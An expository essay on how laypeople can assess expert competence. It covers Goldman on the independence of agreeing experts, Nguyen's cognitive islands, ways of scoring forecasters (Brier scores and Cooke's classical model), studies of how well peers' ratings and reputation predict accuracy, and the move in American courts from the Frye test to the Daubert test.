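Agreement among experts may seem the easiest evidence for a layperson to use, because it only requires counting. Suppose a patient thinks a diagnosis is as likely to be right as wrong, and asks a doctor whose answers are correct 70 per cent of the time. The doctor would confirm 70 of every 100 correct diagnoses and 30 of every 100 incorrect ones. If the doctor confirms this one, the odds that it is right become 7 to 3, a probability of 70 per cent. Each further doctor who confirms it multiplies the odds by 7/3, as long as the doctors make their mistakes independently. If five doctors confirm it, the odds are about 69 to 1, a probability of 98.6 per cent.

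If the other four only repeat what the first doctor said, they would have said yes whether he was right or wrong, so the figure stays at 70 per cent. In an intermediate case, each of the four sometimes copies the first doctor and otherwise judges independently, and the patient cannot tell which they did this time.

| How often each of the other four copies the first | Probability that the diagnosis is right after five yeses |
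|---|---|
| Never | 98.6% |
| Half the time | 87.2% |
| Nine times in ten | 73.4% |
| Always | 70.0% |

Goldman's general condition is that a second expert's agreement adds evidence only if she is more likely to agree with the first when he is right than when he is wrong. How often she agrees with him overall doesn't matter. If she follows him on 40 per cent of questions, chosen without regard to whether he is right, her agreement adds no evidence. She can meet the condition without working separately from him. She could listen to his reasons, look for objections he had missed, and agree only after answering them, because this might lead her to catch a mistake.

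The larger side in a dispute can therefore have the weaker case. If a guru and ten followers who believe whatever he believes say yes, while three independent experts, each as reliable as the guru, say no, the odds are about 5.4 to 1 in favour of the three. Goldman says he would not advise a layperson to believe creationists even if they outnumbered evolutionary scientists, because he thinks creationists depend more on their leaders. His advice assumes that the layperson knows roughly how each group forms its beliefs.

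The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that a patient may treat experts as independent, and count them, unless she has evidence to the contrary. Goldman disagrees because people in the same field have often learned from the same teachers. His position seems safer, since a patient who wrongly assumes independence could be 98.6 per cent confident when she should be 70 per cent.

In *When experts disagree*, Coady accepts that siding with the view that more experts hold is often a bad idea, but he rejects Goldman's principle for explaining why, which is that opinions that depend wholly on one another should count only once. He thinks Goldman's formal argument rests on an illegitimate assumption and the examples of gurus and rumours are unconvincing.

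The arithmetic is correct if followers are equally likely to agree with the guru whether he is right or wrong, but that may not be true of real followers. People choose their gurus, and if they tend to leave the ones whose predictions fail, a guru's success in keeping his followers is some evidence that he is reliable. Similarly, people who know that a rumour is false may refuse to repeat it, so a rumour that has passed through many people has survived some checks. By Goldman's own test, the agreement of such people counts for something, though much less than the same number of independent opinions, particularly if most of the followers joined because the guru was already popular.

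Goldman notes that counting scientists would never help if, as one extreme view of science holds, scientists formed their beliefs entirely by negotiating with one another. With no influence from nature, they would be as likely to agree on a false theory as on a true one. A layperson can treat experts' acceptance as evidence only if the facts have some influence on what they accept.

### Who judges the audience?

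Suppose patients trust a charlatan because the physicians' college accepts him. They then need a reason to trust the college. They could ask the medical schools, but they would need a reason to trust the schools too, and so on. If the patients never reach anything they can check for themselves, they may be relying on a group of people who are all wrong about one another's competence.

Track records can end the regress. Nguyen, in *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, says that he can barely understand what aeronautical engineers say but trusts their discipline because planes rarely fall down. This gives him a reason to trust the engineers' licences and peer review. He can extend this trust to fields whose results he cannot judge. Nuclear engineers rely on particle physics, and anyone can see that reactors work, so a layperson has some reason to believe particle physicists. Goldman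 makes a similar inference from teachers to students. If experts have shown that they are reliable, the people they train probably are too, though some experts are better teachers or stricter examiners than others.

The inference weakens the further the new question is from those the experts have answered successfully. Planes that stay in the air are good evidence that engineers understand wings, but much weaker evidence that they are right about the future price of air travel.

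The question of who qualifies the audience leads to a regress, which is worse for anyone who thinks that acceptance makes an expert an authority. A patient who treats a medical college's acceptance of a doctor as evidence of competence can stop when she finds that the patients of the college's members recover. Someone who holds the acceptance view can't stop there, because that would be appealing to competence. They would need a second audience to accept the college, a third to accept the second, and so on.

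### Cognitive islands

In some fields there may be no results that laypeople can check. Nguyen calls a field subtle if only people with expertise in it can tell good work from bad. He says that a good proof in number theory looks the same to him as machine-made garbage. A cognitive island is a subtle field with no links to other fields whose results outsiders can judge. His most likely candidates are morality and aesthetics. An immoral person would not recognise a wise moral adviser's good advice as good, and no other field seems to depend on moral advice the way nuclear engineering depends on physics.

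The philosopher Michael Cholbi argues that nobody can make use of moral experts, because the only people who need them lack the expertise to identify them. Nguyen replies that Cholbi overlooks everyone between the complete novice and the perfect expert. Someone with generally good moral judgement may know that he often misjudges which jokes will offend people of other races, and he can ask a friend whose judgement he has found sound on other moral questions. A student even has reason to think her adviser wiser than herself if the adviser's arguments keep changing her mind and she later finds her old opinions naive.

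But someone with bad judgement, like the cult members in Lackey's objection, will use it to choose bad advisers. Nguyen expects a member of the Ku Klux Klan to pick an adviser who makes him worse. The adviser's arguments may even change his mind, and he may come to see his earlier, milder opinions as naive. Nguyen thinks people on a cognitive island can become trapped in echo chambers while doing their honest best, because each mistake affects whom they trust next. Other writers have blamed echo chambers on dishonest leaders or lazy followers.

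The members of a group can all make the same mistake. Imagine an order of moral advisers whose founders wrongly believe that it is harmless to deceive outsiders. They test candidates on difficult cases and admit only those who give the answers they consider right. Thirty years later the order has a hundred members, and one of them doubts the founders' view. She finds that the other ninety-nine all hold it, and that many held it before they heard of the order. Even so, she can infer little from their agreement, because the order would have admitted only people who shared the founders' view, whether or not it was right. She would learn more by finding out how many candidates the founders turned away.

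People on a cognitive island may find good advisers but be unable to prove it to others. Nguyen distinguishes finding an expert for oneself from having what he calls a public licence, a way of evaluating experts that everyone accepts. With such a licence, opponents could settle a dispute by consulting the same experts. On a cognitive island, people who disagree about the subject will also disagree about who the experts are.

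Nguyen admits there may be no perfect islands, but some fields come close. He cites Elijah Millgram's suggestion that high-end finance was very hard for outsiders to check before the mortgage crash. The crash was a test everybody could understand, but it came after people had relied on the experts.

### Anderson's checklist

Most public disputes about science are not on cognitive islands, so laypeople may be able to do better. In 2011 the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argued that citizens can tell reliable scientific experts from unreliable ones without judging the science. As Levy describes her criteria, citizens should start with credentials, which they can find with "a simple Google search". A doctorate counts for more than a master's degree, and an active researcher with major grants and awards ranks higher still. Citizens should also consider whether experts are honest, whether they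 respond properly to criticism, and whether other experts agree with them. Anderson thinks many people trust the wrong experts because partisan divisions discourage them from using these criteria, so she recommends more dialogue between political opponents and exposure to a wider range of information.

The checklist would expose many impostors, but it would be less useful against the charlatan, whose colleagues in a great city admire him and who may honestly believe in his remedies. Levy worries more about long-running controversies in which both sides can pass the checklist. Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, allied himself with the campaigners whom historians call "merchants of doubt". Opponents of COVID-19 vaccines cite Robert Malone, who describes himself as the inventor of mRNA technology. Each side can also accuse the other of a financial motive,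 since many climate scientists depend on grants.

Consensus should be harder to imitate, but Levy observes that climate sceptics accept that most scientists disagree with them and attribute the agreement to groupthink. A layperson would find this charge hard to assess because, as Watson noted, no scientist can check everything her work depends on. Co-authors often cannot repeat each other's work. Levy thinks only someone with detailed knowledge of a field can tell how much of this dependence is healthy.

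The charge can greatly weaken the evidence from agreement even if the layperson only half believes it. In the example of the five doctors who all say yes, if the patient thinks it equally likely that the other four are all copying the first and that all five are independent, the probability that the diagnosis is right is only 74 per cent. With twenty others instead of four, it would fall back to about 70 per cent, because that many independent doctors who are each right only 70 per cent of the time would hardly ever be unanimous. Unanimity is less suspicious among more reliable experts, but a layperson who distrusts a profession may not believe that its members are reliable either.

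### Should laypeople adjudicate at all?

Levy concludes that laypeople should stop trying to adjudicate between experts. Experts who judge a question in someone else's field by their own assessment of the evidence commit what philosophers call epistemic trespassing. A virologist, for example, is likely to be unreliable when she decides whether the benefits of a lockdown outweigh its economic costs. Levy argues that a layperson who uses the criteria to adjudicate a scientific dispute is at least as unreliable, because to apply them she must judge, for instance, whether a field's consensus is independent and whether its funding is corrupting. She should therefore have little confidence in her verdict.

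Levy thinks the criteria have a use. People apply them all the time to extend trust from sources they already trust to new ones. Someone who trusts universities will trust a professor she has never heard of, and someone who trusts a sceptical think tank will trust its fellows. Both have checked credentials, but the one who trusts universities does better because universities are more reliable, not because she checked more carefully. On this view, the criteria can't show someone who trusts the wrong institutions that she should trust different ones.

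This is persuasive about long controversies, partly because, as Levy says, if a track record plainly settled the matter, people would usually have used it already and ended the dispute. But that is a weaker reason for giving up on the criteria elsewhere. A low death rate may help a patient who is choosing between two surgeons for the first time, even though death rates have never settled a public controversy. People who trust the wrong adviser can also notice some failures. If a sect's leader announces that the world will end on a certain Friday, his followers don't need to be experts to see on Saturday that he was wrong, though they may accept his excuses.

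Levy admits that "trust well" may not be very useful advice. He would rather change the signals people receive, so that reliable news sources reach more people and genuine experts are easier to find than charlatans. He compares this to how governments, trade associations and stock exchanges developed other ways to vouch for quality when towns grew too large for buyers to know sellers personally.

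Levy's proposal doesn't remove the regress, because somebody must decide which sources are reliable, and he acknowledges that governments or companies could abuse that power. But a food inspector can test milk in ways that a shopper can't, and the public can find out whether people who drank the milk she approved got sick. On a cognitive island, the inspectors would have to come from the group they were inspecting.

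## Measuring competence, and how well reputation matches it

To test an adviser's competence, somebody has to record the adviser's claims, establish the true answers independently, and decide how to score the difference. Researchers have done this with surgeons, ecologists, political commentators and specialists in nuclear accidents. Some also recorded how highly other people thought of each expert, so their results show how often the experts with the best reputations are right.

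### Accuracy, calibration and the Brier score

The simplest score is accuracy, the share of an adviser's answers that are right, but it doesn't account for how confident she was. Calibration is how closely her stated confidence matches how often her claims prove true. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 70 per cent chance of rain, it rains about 70 per cent of the time.

Calibration alone isn't enough either. Suppose three doctors examine the same ten patients, five of whom have pneumonia, and state the probability that each patient has it. The first doctor says 50 per cent every time. She is perfectly calibrated, because half the patients have pneumonia, but she hasn't helped anyone decide whom to treat.

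The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, depends on both calibration and the ability to tell cases apart. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability of pneumonia and the outcome, which is 1 if the patient has pneumonia and 0 if not. Lower scores are better, and 0 is perfect.

| Doctor | What she says | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| First | 50% for all ten patients | 0.25 |
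| Second | 80% for five patients, four of whom have pneumonia, and 20% for the other five, one of whom has it | 0.16 |
| Third | 100% for the same five patients and 0% for the others | 0.20 |

The second and third doctors pick out the same patients, but the third is overconfident and incurs large penalties for her two mistakes. Under this score, a doctor who exaggerates her confidence does worse on average. A doctor who thinks a patient has an 80 per cent chance of pneumonia can expect a penalty of 0.16 if she says so, and 0.20 if she says 100 per cent.

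### Cooke's classical model

Many advisers estimate quantities, such as how much an ice sheet will add to sea level. In the 1980s the mathematician Roger Cooke developed a method called the classical model to score such estimates. Governments and companies have since used it for questions about nuclear safety, food-borne disease and the long volcanic eruption on Montserrat.

The analyst begins by asking the experts seed questions, whose true answers she knows or will soon know and they don't. A forensic laboratory can test an examiner in much the same way, by slipping a sample of known origin into the examiner's work. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) gives an example from a food safety study, which asked how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella in 2016 (the answer was 200).

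For each question, an expert gives three numbers. She thinks the true value has a 5 per cent chance of lying below the first, a 50 per cent chance of lying below the second and a 95 per cent chance of lying below the third. The numbers divide the possible answers into four intervals. If she is well calibrated, then over many questions about 5 per cent of the true answers will fall in the lowest interval, 45 per cent in each of the middle two, and 5 per cent in the highest.

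The calibration score compares these percentages with what happened. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, sets out the formula. If O is the number of true answers in an interval and E is the number expected there, the analyst adds up the following over the four intervals:

T = 2 × Σ O × ln(O / E)

An interval that contains no answers adds nothing to T. T is zero if the answers fall exactly as expected, and it grows as they depart from that pattern. The calibration score is the p-value of T, which is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. The analyst reads it from a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. With ten seed questions, the expected numbers of answers in the four intervals are 0.5, 4.5, 4.5 and 0.5.

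| True answers in each interval | T | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 2, 2, 3 | 15.0 | 0.002 |
| 0, 5, 5, 0 | 2.1 | 0.55 |
| 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.9 | 0.83 |

The expert in the first row is badly overconfident, because six of the ten answers fell outside ranges that she said were 90 per cent likely to contain them. The expert in the second row may be too cautious, but ten questions are too few to tell, because a perfectly calibrated expert would have all ten answers inside such ranges about 35 per cent of the time. The third row shows the best result possible with ten questions.

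An expert could be well calibrated by giving very wide ranges, so Cooke adds an information score. For each question, the analyst takes a range that covers every expert's numbers and the true answer, and extends it by 10 per cent at each end. She multiplies the probability p of each interval by ln(p / r), where r is the share of the range that the interval occupies, and adds up the results. If the range runs from 0 to 100, an expert who answers 40, 50 and 60 scores 1.15, and one who answers 20, 50 and 80 scores 0.23. An expert's overall information score is the average over all questions.

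An expert's weight in the final forecast is proportional to her calibration score multiplied by her information score. If her calibration score falls below a cut-off, she gets no weight. The analyst chooses the cut-off that gives the combined forecast the best score. Suppose the overconfident expert in the first row usually gives narrow ranges like 40 to 60, and the cautious one in the second row gives wide ranges like 20 to 80. Even without a cut-off, the cautious expert gets about 60 times as much weight, because calibration scores vary much more than information scores.

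A p-value is an odd measure of quality, though, because it depends on how many questions the expert answered. If the overconfident expert answered twenty questions with results of 6, 4, 4 and 6, her score would fall from 0.002 to about 0.000001, although she would be no more overconfident than before. The score measures how strong the evidence of her miscalibration is, not how badly miscalibrated she is.

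The p-value is also accurate only if the seed questions are independent. *Anticipated impacts of Brexit scenarios on UK food prices* (2019) used past changes in food prices as seed questions for experts who were forecasting future ones. If a jump in the price of oil had moved many of those prices at once, a good expert who didn't foresee it would have missed many questions for a single reason. In Calleo's simulations of related questions, the standard test rejected up to 68 per cent of perfectly calibrated experts, instead of the 5 per cent it should have rejected. Calleo estimates that in three published social science studies, 18 to 21 seed questions carried only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones.

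### How many cases a track record needs

Suppose one adviser is right 90 per cent of the time and another 80 per cent. If each answers ten questions, the worse adviser will equal or beat the better one about 38 per cent of the time. Researchers usually want a test that finds a difference between equally good advisers only 5 per cent of the time and detects a real gap of the expected size 80 per cent of the time. The number of cases each adviser then needs is approximately:

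(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.2) / (0.9 − 0.8)² = 196

The first two numbers come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5 and 80 per cent standards. Each adviser therefore needs about 200 cases, or nearly 700 if the second adviser is right 85 per cent of the time. Giving both advisers the same cases can reduce the number needed. About 80 cases would be enough, instead of 200, if the weaker adviser missed every case that the stronger one missed.

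An AI system can answer 200 test questions in minutes, but a surgeon who performs one major operation a week would need almost four years to build a record that long. Seed questions are quicker, but as *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) points out, they take up experts' time, which analysts have to weigh against better estimates. The 49 studies that Cooke and colleagues analysed averaged about twelve seed questions each. A stated range reveals more than a right or wrong answer, but twelve questions will still often rank two experts in the wrong order.

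### Whether good performance lasts

A track record is useful only if experts who did well on old questions also do well on new ones. Critics doubted that Cooke's early results showed this. Weighting experts by their performance on seed questions easily beat the usual alternative of weighting them equally. But *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) notes that the comparison used the same seed questions used to set the weights, and scored the results with Cooke's own formula.

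Cooke and colleagues addressed the first complaint by using about 80 per cent of each study's seed questions to set the weights and scoring the combined forecasts on the rest. They repeated this for different splits of the questions. Performance weights did better than equal weights in 42 of the 49 studies, which included 530 experts and 580 seed questions. The gain came from narrower ranges, while calibration was slightly worse, with an average score of 0.43 compared with 0.54.

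The second complaint still applies to that result, but the same paper reports a comparison that does not use Cooke's formula. It measures how far the middle of each combined forecast lay from the true answer. Averaging the experts' best guesses gave typical errors 1.65 times as large as those of the best performance-weighted forecast, and 1.46 times as large as those of a forecast that combined the experts' full ranges with equal weights. Most of the improvement therefore came from asking experts how uncertain they were, and comparatively little from identifying the better ones.

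In the paper's other test, which bears more directly on whether competence lasts, the researchers randomly shuffled answers among the members of each panel. If the differences between experts were due to luck, the shuffled panels should have looked like the real ones, but the real panels contained larger differences than shuffling could plausibly produce. So some experts were better than their colleagues, at least across the questions in one sitting, though their colleagues may not have known which ones.

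### What colleagues' opinions predict

Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011), in *Expert Status and Performance*, tested whether experts can tell how well their colleagues will perform. They ran six workshops in Australia and New Zealand for 123 specialists in medicine, animal and plant health, and ecology. Participants described their backgrounds to one another, in some workshops for only about a minute each, then privately rated how well everyone, including themselves, would do on factual questions in their field. The study measured each expert's status by the average rating the others gave them. Each group then answered five to ten questions, discussed the results, and answered again. The correct answers came from sources such as unpublished experiments.

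The participants agreed closely about who the experts were. Correlations between people's ratings of themselves and their colleagues' ratings of them ranged from 0.68 to 0.94, and people with more years of experience got higher ratings. But status predicted accuracy poorly. Correlations between status and error in the final answers ranged from −0.47 (better-regarded experts were more accurate) to 0.12 (they were less accurate), and none was statistically significant.

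Burgman and colleagues conclude that status cannot identify the best performers and that "the only way to identify them is to test participants". Their results are good evidence against a strong link between status and accuracy, but a modest link remains possible. In a group of 20, a correlation had to be about 0.44 or stronger to be significant. Better-regarded experts tended to do better in five of the six correlations for the final answers, and the average correlation, weighted by group size, is about −0.18. Five or ten questions are also too few to measure an individual's accuracy well, so even someone who judged colleagues well would have seemed worse at it than she was.

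It gives better support to the suggestion that a client who can consult several experts may get a more accurate answer by letting them talk and then averaging their answers than by looking for the most eminent one. After discussion, a group's average answer was usually at least as accurate as the answers its most highly regarded member had given beforehand, except in one workshop where that member did slightly better. Discussion improved the average accuracy of every group, and in a workshop on frogs some of the most experienced participants improved most.

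Other outward signs of standing are little better as guides to competence. *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* compared 76 people who answered questions about the Great Barrier Reef. Title, affiliation, age and previous work as an adviser made no clear difference to performance. The 54 who had published at least one report or paper were somewhat better calibrated than the 22 who hadn't.

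Citations measure acceptance by fellow specialists more directly, since researchers usually cite work they think is worth using. In *On the Performance of Social Network and Likelihood Based Expert Weighting Schemes*, Cooke, ElSaadany and Huang took seven panels from a large European and American study of nuclear accidents and weighted each expert by how often the other panel members had cited her. By their count, these citation weights did better than equal weights in four panels. Performance weights did best in all seven, which is unsurprising because the same seed questions were used to set and test them.

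The relationship between citations and performance varied widely between panels. The most cited experts tended to perform best on the panels about how radioactive material disperses in the air and how it passes through farm animals. They tended to perform worst on the panel about the early effects of radiation on health, where weighting experts by citations instead of equally reduced the calibration score from 0.09 to 0.002. Each panel had only four to eight experts, so one highly cited expert who answered badly could produce such a reversal.

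### Fame and a good manner

The psychologist Philip Tetlock studied experts whose audience is the public. Over almost 20 years, he asked 284 specialists to forecast political and economic events. *Forecasting tournaments* (2014) puts the total at about 29,000 predictions. The often-quoted figure of 82,361 probably counts each possible outcome separately. Jason Collins explains in *Expert Political Judgment* that each question had three possible outcomes, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position.

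The specialists struggled to outperform even simple statistical models, and the famous ones did worse than the rest. Menand's *Everybody's an Expert* quotes Tetlock's finding that "experts in demand" were more overconfident than their less prominent colleagues. Tetlock told Knowledge at Wharton that diffidence is the wrong strategy for an expert who wants media attention. If so, producers are choosing guests for a quality that makes forecasts worse. Companies and governments that pay for forecasts may not be much more careful. According to *Who Cares About Forecast Accuracy?* (Cato Unbound, 2011), they spend enormous sums on forecasts and little or nothing on checking them.

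An acceptance theorist can reply that television producers are not a qualified audience. But contributors to top journals have their peers' approval, and Tetlock saw no reason to think they were better than attentive newspaper readers at judging where events were heading. The finding is about forecasting, and he thinks political experts are bad at that but good at asking questions and imagining possible futures. *Forecasting tournaments* adds that his study gave the experts no incentive to do their best.

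A 1973 experiment showed that a good manner can win favourable ratings for a lecturer who knows nothing about his subject. Donald Naftulin, John Ware and Frank Donnelly hired an actor, introduced him as Dr Myron L. Fox, and had him lecture to psychiatrists, psychologists and social-work educators on the use of game theory in training physicians. They had coached him to mix contradictions, invented words and irrelevant jokes into the talk. His listeners and two further groups who watched a recording, 55 people in all, rated the lecture favourably, and none of them detected the hoax.

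Dr Fox resembles the charlatan whom a college of physicians admits, except that his listeners didn't work in his supposed field. A game theorist would probably have caught him within minutes. The experiment shows that an educated audience can enjoy a lecture, think it has learned something, and be wrong about whether the speaker knows the subject. It doesn't show that manner matters more than content, because it had no genuine lecture for comparison.

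### Surgeons who watch one another operate

Peers have done much better when they judged the work without knowing whose it was. For *Surgical skill and complication rates after bariatric surgery* (2013), Birkmeyer, Finks and colleagues asked 20 surgeons in Michigan to each submit one video of themselves performing a gastric bypass, a weight-loss operation. At least ten other surgeons rated each video from 1 to 5 without knowing who was operating. The researchers then compared the ratings with the records of 10,343 patients, adjusting for differences in the patients' risks.

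Complications followed 14.5 per cent of operations by the lowest-rated quarter of surgeons and 5.2 per cent of those by the highest-rated quarter. Death rates were 0.26 and 0.05 per cent. Each surgeon was rated on a single video of their own choosing, yet the ratings predicted these large differences. But each quarter contained only five surgeons, and better surgeons may also have worked with better nurses and anaesthetists.

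The ratings did not predict every outcome that mattered to patients. *Video Ratings of Surgical Skill and Late Outcomes of Bariatric Surgery* found that a year after the operation, patients of the highest- and lowest-rated surgeons had lost almost the same share of their excess weight. Diabetes had cleared up slightly more often among patients of the lowest-rated surgeons. Surgical skill helps prevent bleeding and leaks, but weight loss over a year presumably depends more on how the bypass changes digestion and on what the patient eats.

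Later studies of other operations have given mixed results. *Supporting laparoscopic general surgery training with digital technology* describes a study of 61 operations to remove all or part of the stomach, in which a low rating was associated with much higher odds of a major complication. Wang, Wilder and colleagues (2024), in *Surgeon Skill and Perioperative Outcomes in Robot-Assisted Partial Nephrectomy*, studied ten surgeons who removed kidney tumours from 569 patients. A rating one point higher was associated with a readmission rate 5.7 percentage points lower, and surgeons with higher ratings also left cancer at the edge of the removed tissue less often. But with only ten surgeons, two or three unusual ones could account for much of the pattern.

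In the most recent study, *Manual Video-Based Skill Assessment Does Not Predict Postoperative Outcomes*, Favazza, Rubinov and colleagues (2026) examined 164 complex robotic operations on the stomach, oesophagus, liver and pancreas. At least two expert surgeons rated each video, again without knowing who was operating, and the ratings did not predict complications. But the ratings hardly varied, with an average of 19.9 on a scale from 5 to 25 and a standard deviation of less than 1. If nearly all the surgeons were about equally skilled, or the raters could not tell them apart, complications would have depended mainly on how ill the patients were and how difficult the operation was. The study therefore suggests that ratings are much less useful where everyone operating is already an expert, but it does not refute the Michigan result.

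### When peers judge well

The surgeons in Michigan had an advantage over the ecologists and doctors in Burgman's workshops because they saw their colleagues at work. The workshop participants often had only short summaries of people's careers, and they seem to have judged them by their years of experience. The physicists who marked Harry Collins's answers had the same advantage as the surgeons, because they could read his work, which didn't have his name on it.

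Competence is also easier to measure when competent people do the job in much the same way. A letter to the journal that published the Michigan study, *Surgical Skill and Complication Rates after Bariatric Surgery* (2014), pointed out that the technique for a gastric bypass is fairly standard and expressed doubt that the finding would extend to other operations. Where several good methods exist, a rater may mark someone down for using an unfamiliar one.

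The raters must also have had a chance to learn what good work looks like. In 2009 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who had long disagreed about whether to trust experts' intuitions, agreed on two conditions for trusting them. The environment must contain regular cues to what will happen, and the expert must have had enough practice and feedback to learn those cues. Firefighters can meet these conditions because burning buildings behave in fairly regular ways and firefighters soon see whether they were right. People who pick shares or forecast politics decades ahead generally can't. Kahneman and Klein added that experts' confidence is a poor guide to whether the conditions hold.

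Rating a colleague is itself an expert judgement, so it should need the same conditions. A surgeon has often seen clumsy stitching lead to a leak within days, but a political scientist who reads a colleague's forecast for 2040 has had no comparable training in which forecasts come true. This would explain why peers can clearly agree on who is good and still be wrong. *Uncertainty in experts' judgments exposes the vulnerability of research reporting anecdotes* gives an extreme example, in which experts who interpreted anecdotes about clever animals judged no better than laypeople. There is no agreed way to find out what the animal was thinking.

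These explanations fit the results, but no study has tested them separately. Researchers could ask ecologists to rate one another's anonymous written reasoning instead of their careers. If those ratings predicted accuracy, the problem in the workshops would have been the information participants used to judge one another, and if not, the problem might lie in ecology itself.

### What scores leave out

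The fields in which peers are likely to judge badly are often the fields in which researchers can't score anyone. An engineer who designs a nuclear waste repository will die long before anyone can tell whether it leaked. Analysts can ask her seed questions about existing mines and tunnels, but they have to assume that someone who answers those well will also judge the repository well. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* acknowledges that researchers can rarely test performance weights on the questions clients asked.

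Even quick, clear results can mislead if advisers face different cases. Suppose two surgeons each operate on 1,000 patients.

| | Deaths among high-risk patients | Deaths among low-risk patients | Overall death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon A | 80 of 800 (10%) | 2 of 200 (1%) | 8.2% |
| Surgeon B | 30 of 200 (15%) | 16 of 800 (2%) | 4.6% |

Surgeon A is better with both kinds of patient but has the higher overall death rate, because other doctors send her the hardest cases. Statisticians can correct for this only if the records show which patients were at high risk. Wang and colleagues adjusted for the size and position of each tumour, yet the higher-rated surgeons still more often cut off the kidney's blood supply for over half an hour. Wang and colleagues suspect that these surgeons were getting difficult cases that the records did not fully describe.

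Advice can also remove the evidence that would test it. If an engineer condemns a bridge and the council closes it, nobody learns whether it would have fallen. A doctor who sends patients home may never hear about those who went to another hospital. In both cases the record contains only some of the adviser's judgements, and it may omit successes as well as mistakes.

Nguyen objects to the demand for such records. In *Transparency Is Surveillance*, he argues that experts often act for reasons that only other experts can appreciate. If they have to justify themselves to outsiders, they may invent reasons that outsiders will accept, or do only what they can justify to them. He thinks the second response is more worrying because it changes the work. For example, a surgeon whose hospital publishes death rates may refuse to perform a dangerous operation even when it offers the patient the best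 chance of survival, which would improve her record while making her patients' care worse.

Nguyen accepts that transparency exposes corruption and bias, but argues that it also does harm. The harm seems greatest where outsiders can measure only a small part of an expert's work. A confidential test with seed questions does less harm than a published league table because it gives a surgeon no reason to turn patients away, but patients can't consult it. A hospital could instead ask other surgeons to review the cases she refused as well as those she accepted. This would catch a surgeon who refuses patients to protect her record, but patients would then be relying on her colleagues' opinion of her.

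## How courts have chosen between the two tests

Courts also have to judge experts whose work they cannot check, and must do so by a stated rule. In an American jury trial, the judge decides whether the jurors may hear an expert, and the jurors decide whether to believe her. For much of the twentieth century, many judges admitted testimony based on a new scientific technique only if specialists accepted the technique. Since 1993, federal judges have had to ask whether the technique is reliable, and they treat specialists' acceptance as one sign that it is.

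### Frye and general acceptance

James Alphonso Frye confessed to a murder, took it back, and stood trial in Washington, D.C. His lawyers wanted the jury to hear from a scientist who had given him a lie-detector test based on systolic blood pressure. *Frye's Backstory* (2014) identifies the psychologist William Moulton Marston as the device's inventor. The theory was that lying takes effort, telling the truth does not, and the effort shows in the blood pressure. A nervous but truthful person's pressure should start high and then fall, while a liar's should climb as the questions approach the lie. The trial judge refused to admit the testimony and rejected an offer to repeat the test in front of the jury. The jury convicted Frye of second-degree murder.

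On appeal, Frye's lawyers argued that skilled witnesses may testify about anything that takes special study to understand. In *Frye v. United States*, Van Orsdel (1923) also required the principle behind the testimony to have gained "general acceptance in the particular field in which it belongs", but he cited no earlier case for this requirement. The blood-pressure test had not gained this acceptance, so the court upheld the conviction.

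Van Orsdel was trying to say when a discovery passes from an experimental stage to a demonstrable one, which suggests that he saw acceptance as evidence that a technique works. But a judge who applies his rule can stop once she knows what the specialists think. The rule appeals mainly because a layperson can often find that out, but it keeps a sound new technique out of court until enough specialists accept it.

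The rule also requires the judge to pick the specialists. Van Orsdel looked to "physiological and psychological authorities". If he had asked only people who used blood pressure to detect lies, he would probably have found general acceptance, since few people adopt a technique they think is worthless. The Supreme Court of California faced this problem in *People v. Kelly* (1976), where a police officer testified that other experts accepted voiceprints, a way of identifying speakers from graphs of their speech. The court doubted that a man who had built his career on the technique could judge its standing impartially. Judges who apply the rule therefore face the regress over who qualifies the audience, and they usually end it by choosing a field.

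In 1972, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia said in *United States v. Zeiger* that the ruling on lie detectors had never been disturbed.

### Daubert and reliability

The case that ended the acceptance test in federal courts concerned Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness. The families of two boys with serious birth defects sued the manufacturer, Merrell Dow. The company's expert had reviewed more than 30 published studies, covering over 130,000 patients, and none had found that the drug caused malformations. The families' eight experts relied on animal studies, the drug's chemical structure, and new calculations from the data in the published studies. The lower courts excluded this evidence because specialists did not generally accept such methods as proof that a drug harms people.

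The U.S. Supreme Court, in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals, Inc* (1993), set that decision aside. Congress had enacted the Federal Rules of Evidence in 1975, and the Court found nothing in them that made general acceptance "a necessary precondition" for scientific evidence. It gave the trial judge the task of ensuring that an expert's testimony is relevant and has a reliable basis. The opinion suggested several questions for judges to ask:

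- Can anyone test the theory or technique, and has anyone done so?
- How often does it give the wrong answer?
- Are there standards that control how people use it?
- Have other specialists reviewed it, for instance before publication?
- Do specialists in the field generally accept it?

The National Research Council's *The Age of Expert Testimony* (2002) lists four criteria, leaving out the standards, and describes them as "neither mandatory nor exclusive". Acceptance is still on the list, and the Court thought judges could properly be sceptical of a well-known technique that had won little support. But a judge may now admit evidence that most specialists have not yet accepted, or exclude evidence that they all accept. The change did not help the families, because in 1995 the appeals court applied the new test to the same experts and excluded their testimony again.

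In *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999), the Supreme Court extended the judge's task to all experts, including engineers and others who rely on experience. A tyre had blown out on a minivan, killing a passenger, and an expert who had examined the tyre by eye and touch blamed a defect. The Court upheld the trial judge's decision to exclude his testimony. It also explained that acceptance alone could not be enough, because general acceptance doesn't help to show that testimony is reliable when the whole discipline is unreliable, as with astrology or necromancy. An astrologer could satisfy Van Orsdel's rule if the judge treated astrologers as the relevant field, but would fail under *Kumho* whichever field the judge chose.

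The Court still considered acceptance useful for judging skills that come only from experience. Its example was a perfume tester who can distinguish 140 odours at a sniff. A judge might ask whether others in his trade would recognise his training as adequate, although in his case she could also test the skill directly by covering the labels on some bottles and asking him to identify the scents.

Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence now contains the test. The expert must have suitable knowledge or experience, and the testimony must help the jury, rest on sufficient facts or data, come from reliable principles and methods, and reflect a reliable application of those methods to the case. The rule does not mention acceptance by other experts, though judges still consider it when they decide whether a method is reliable.

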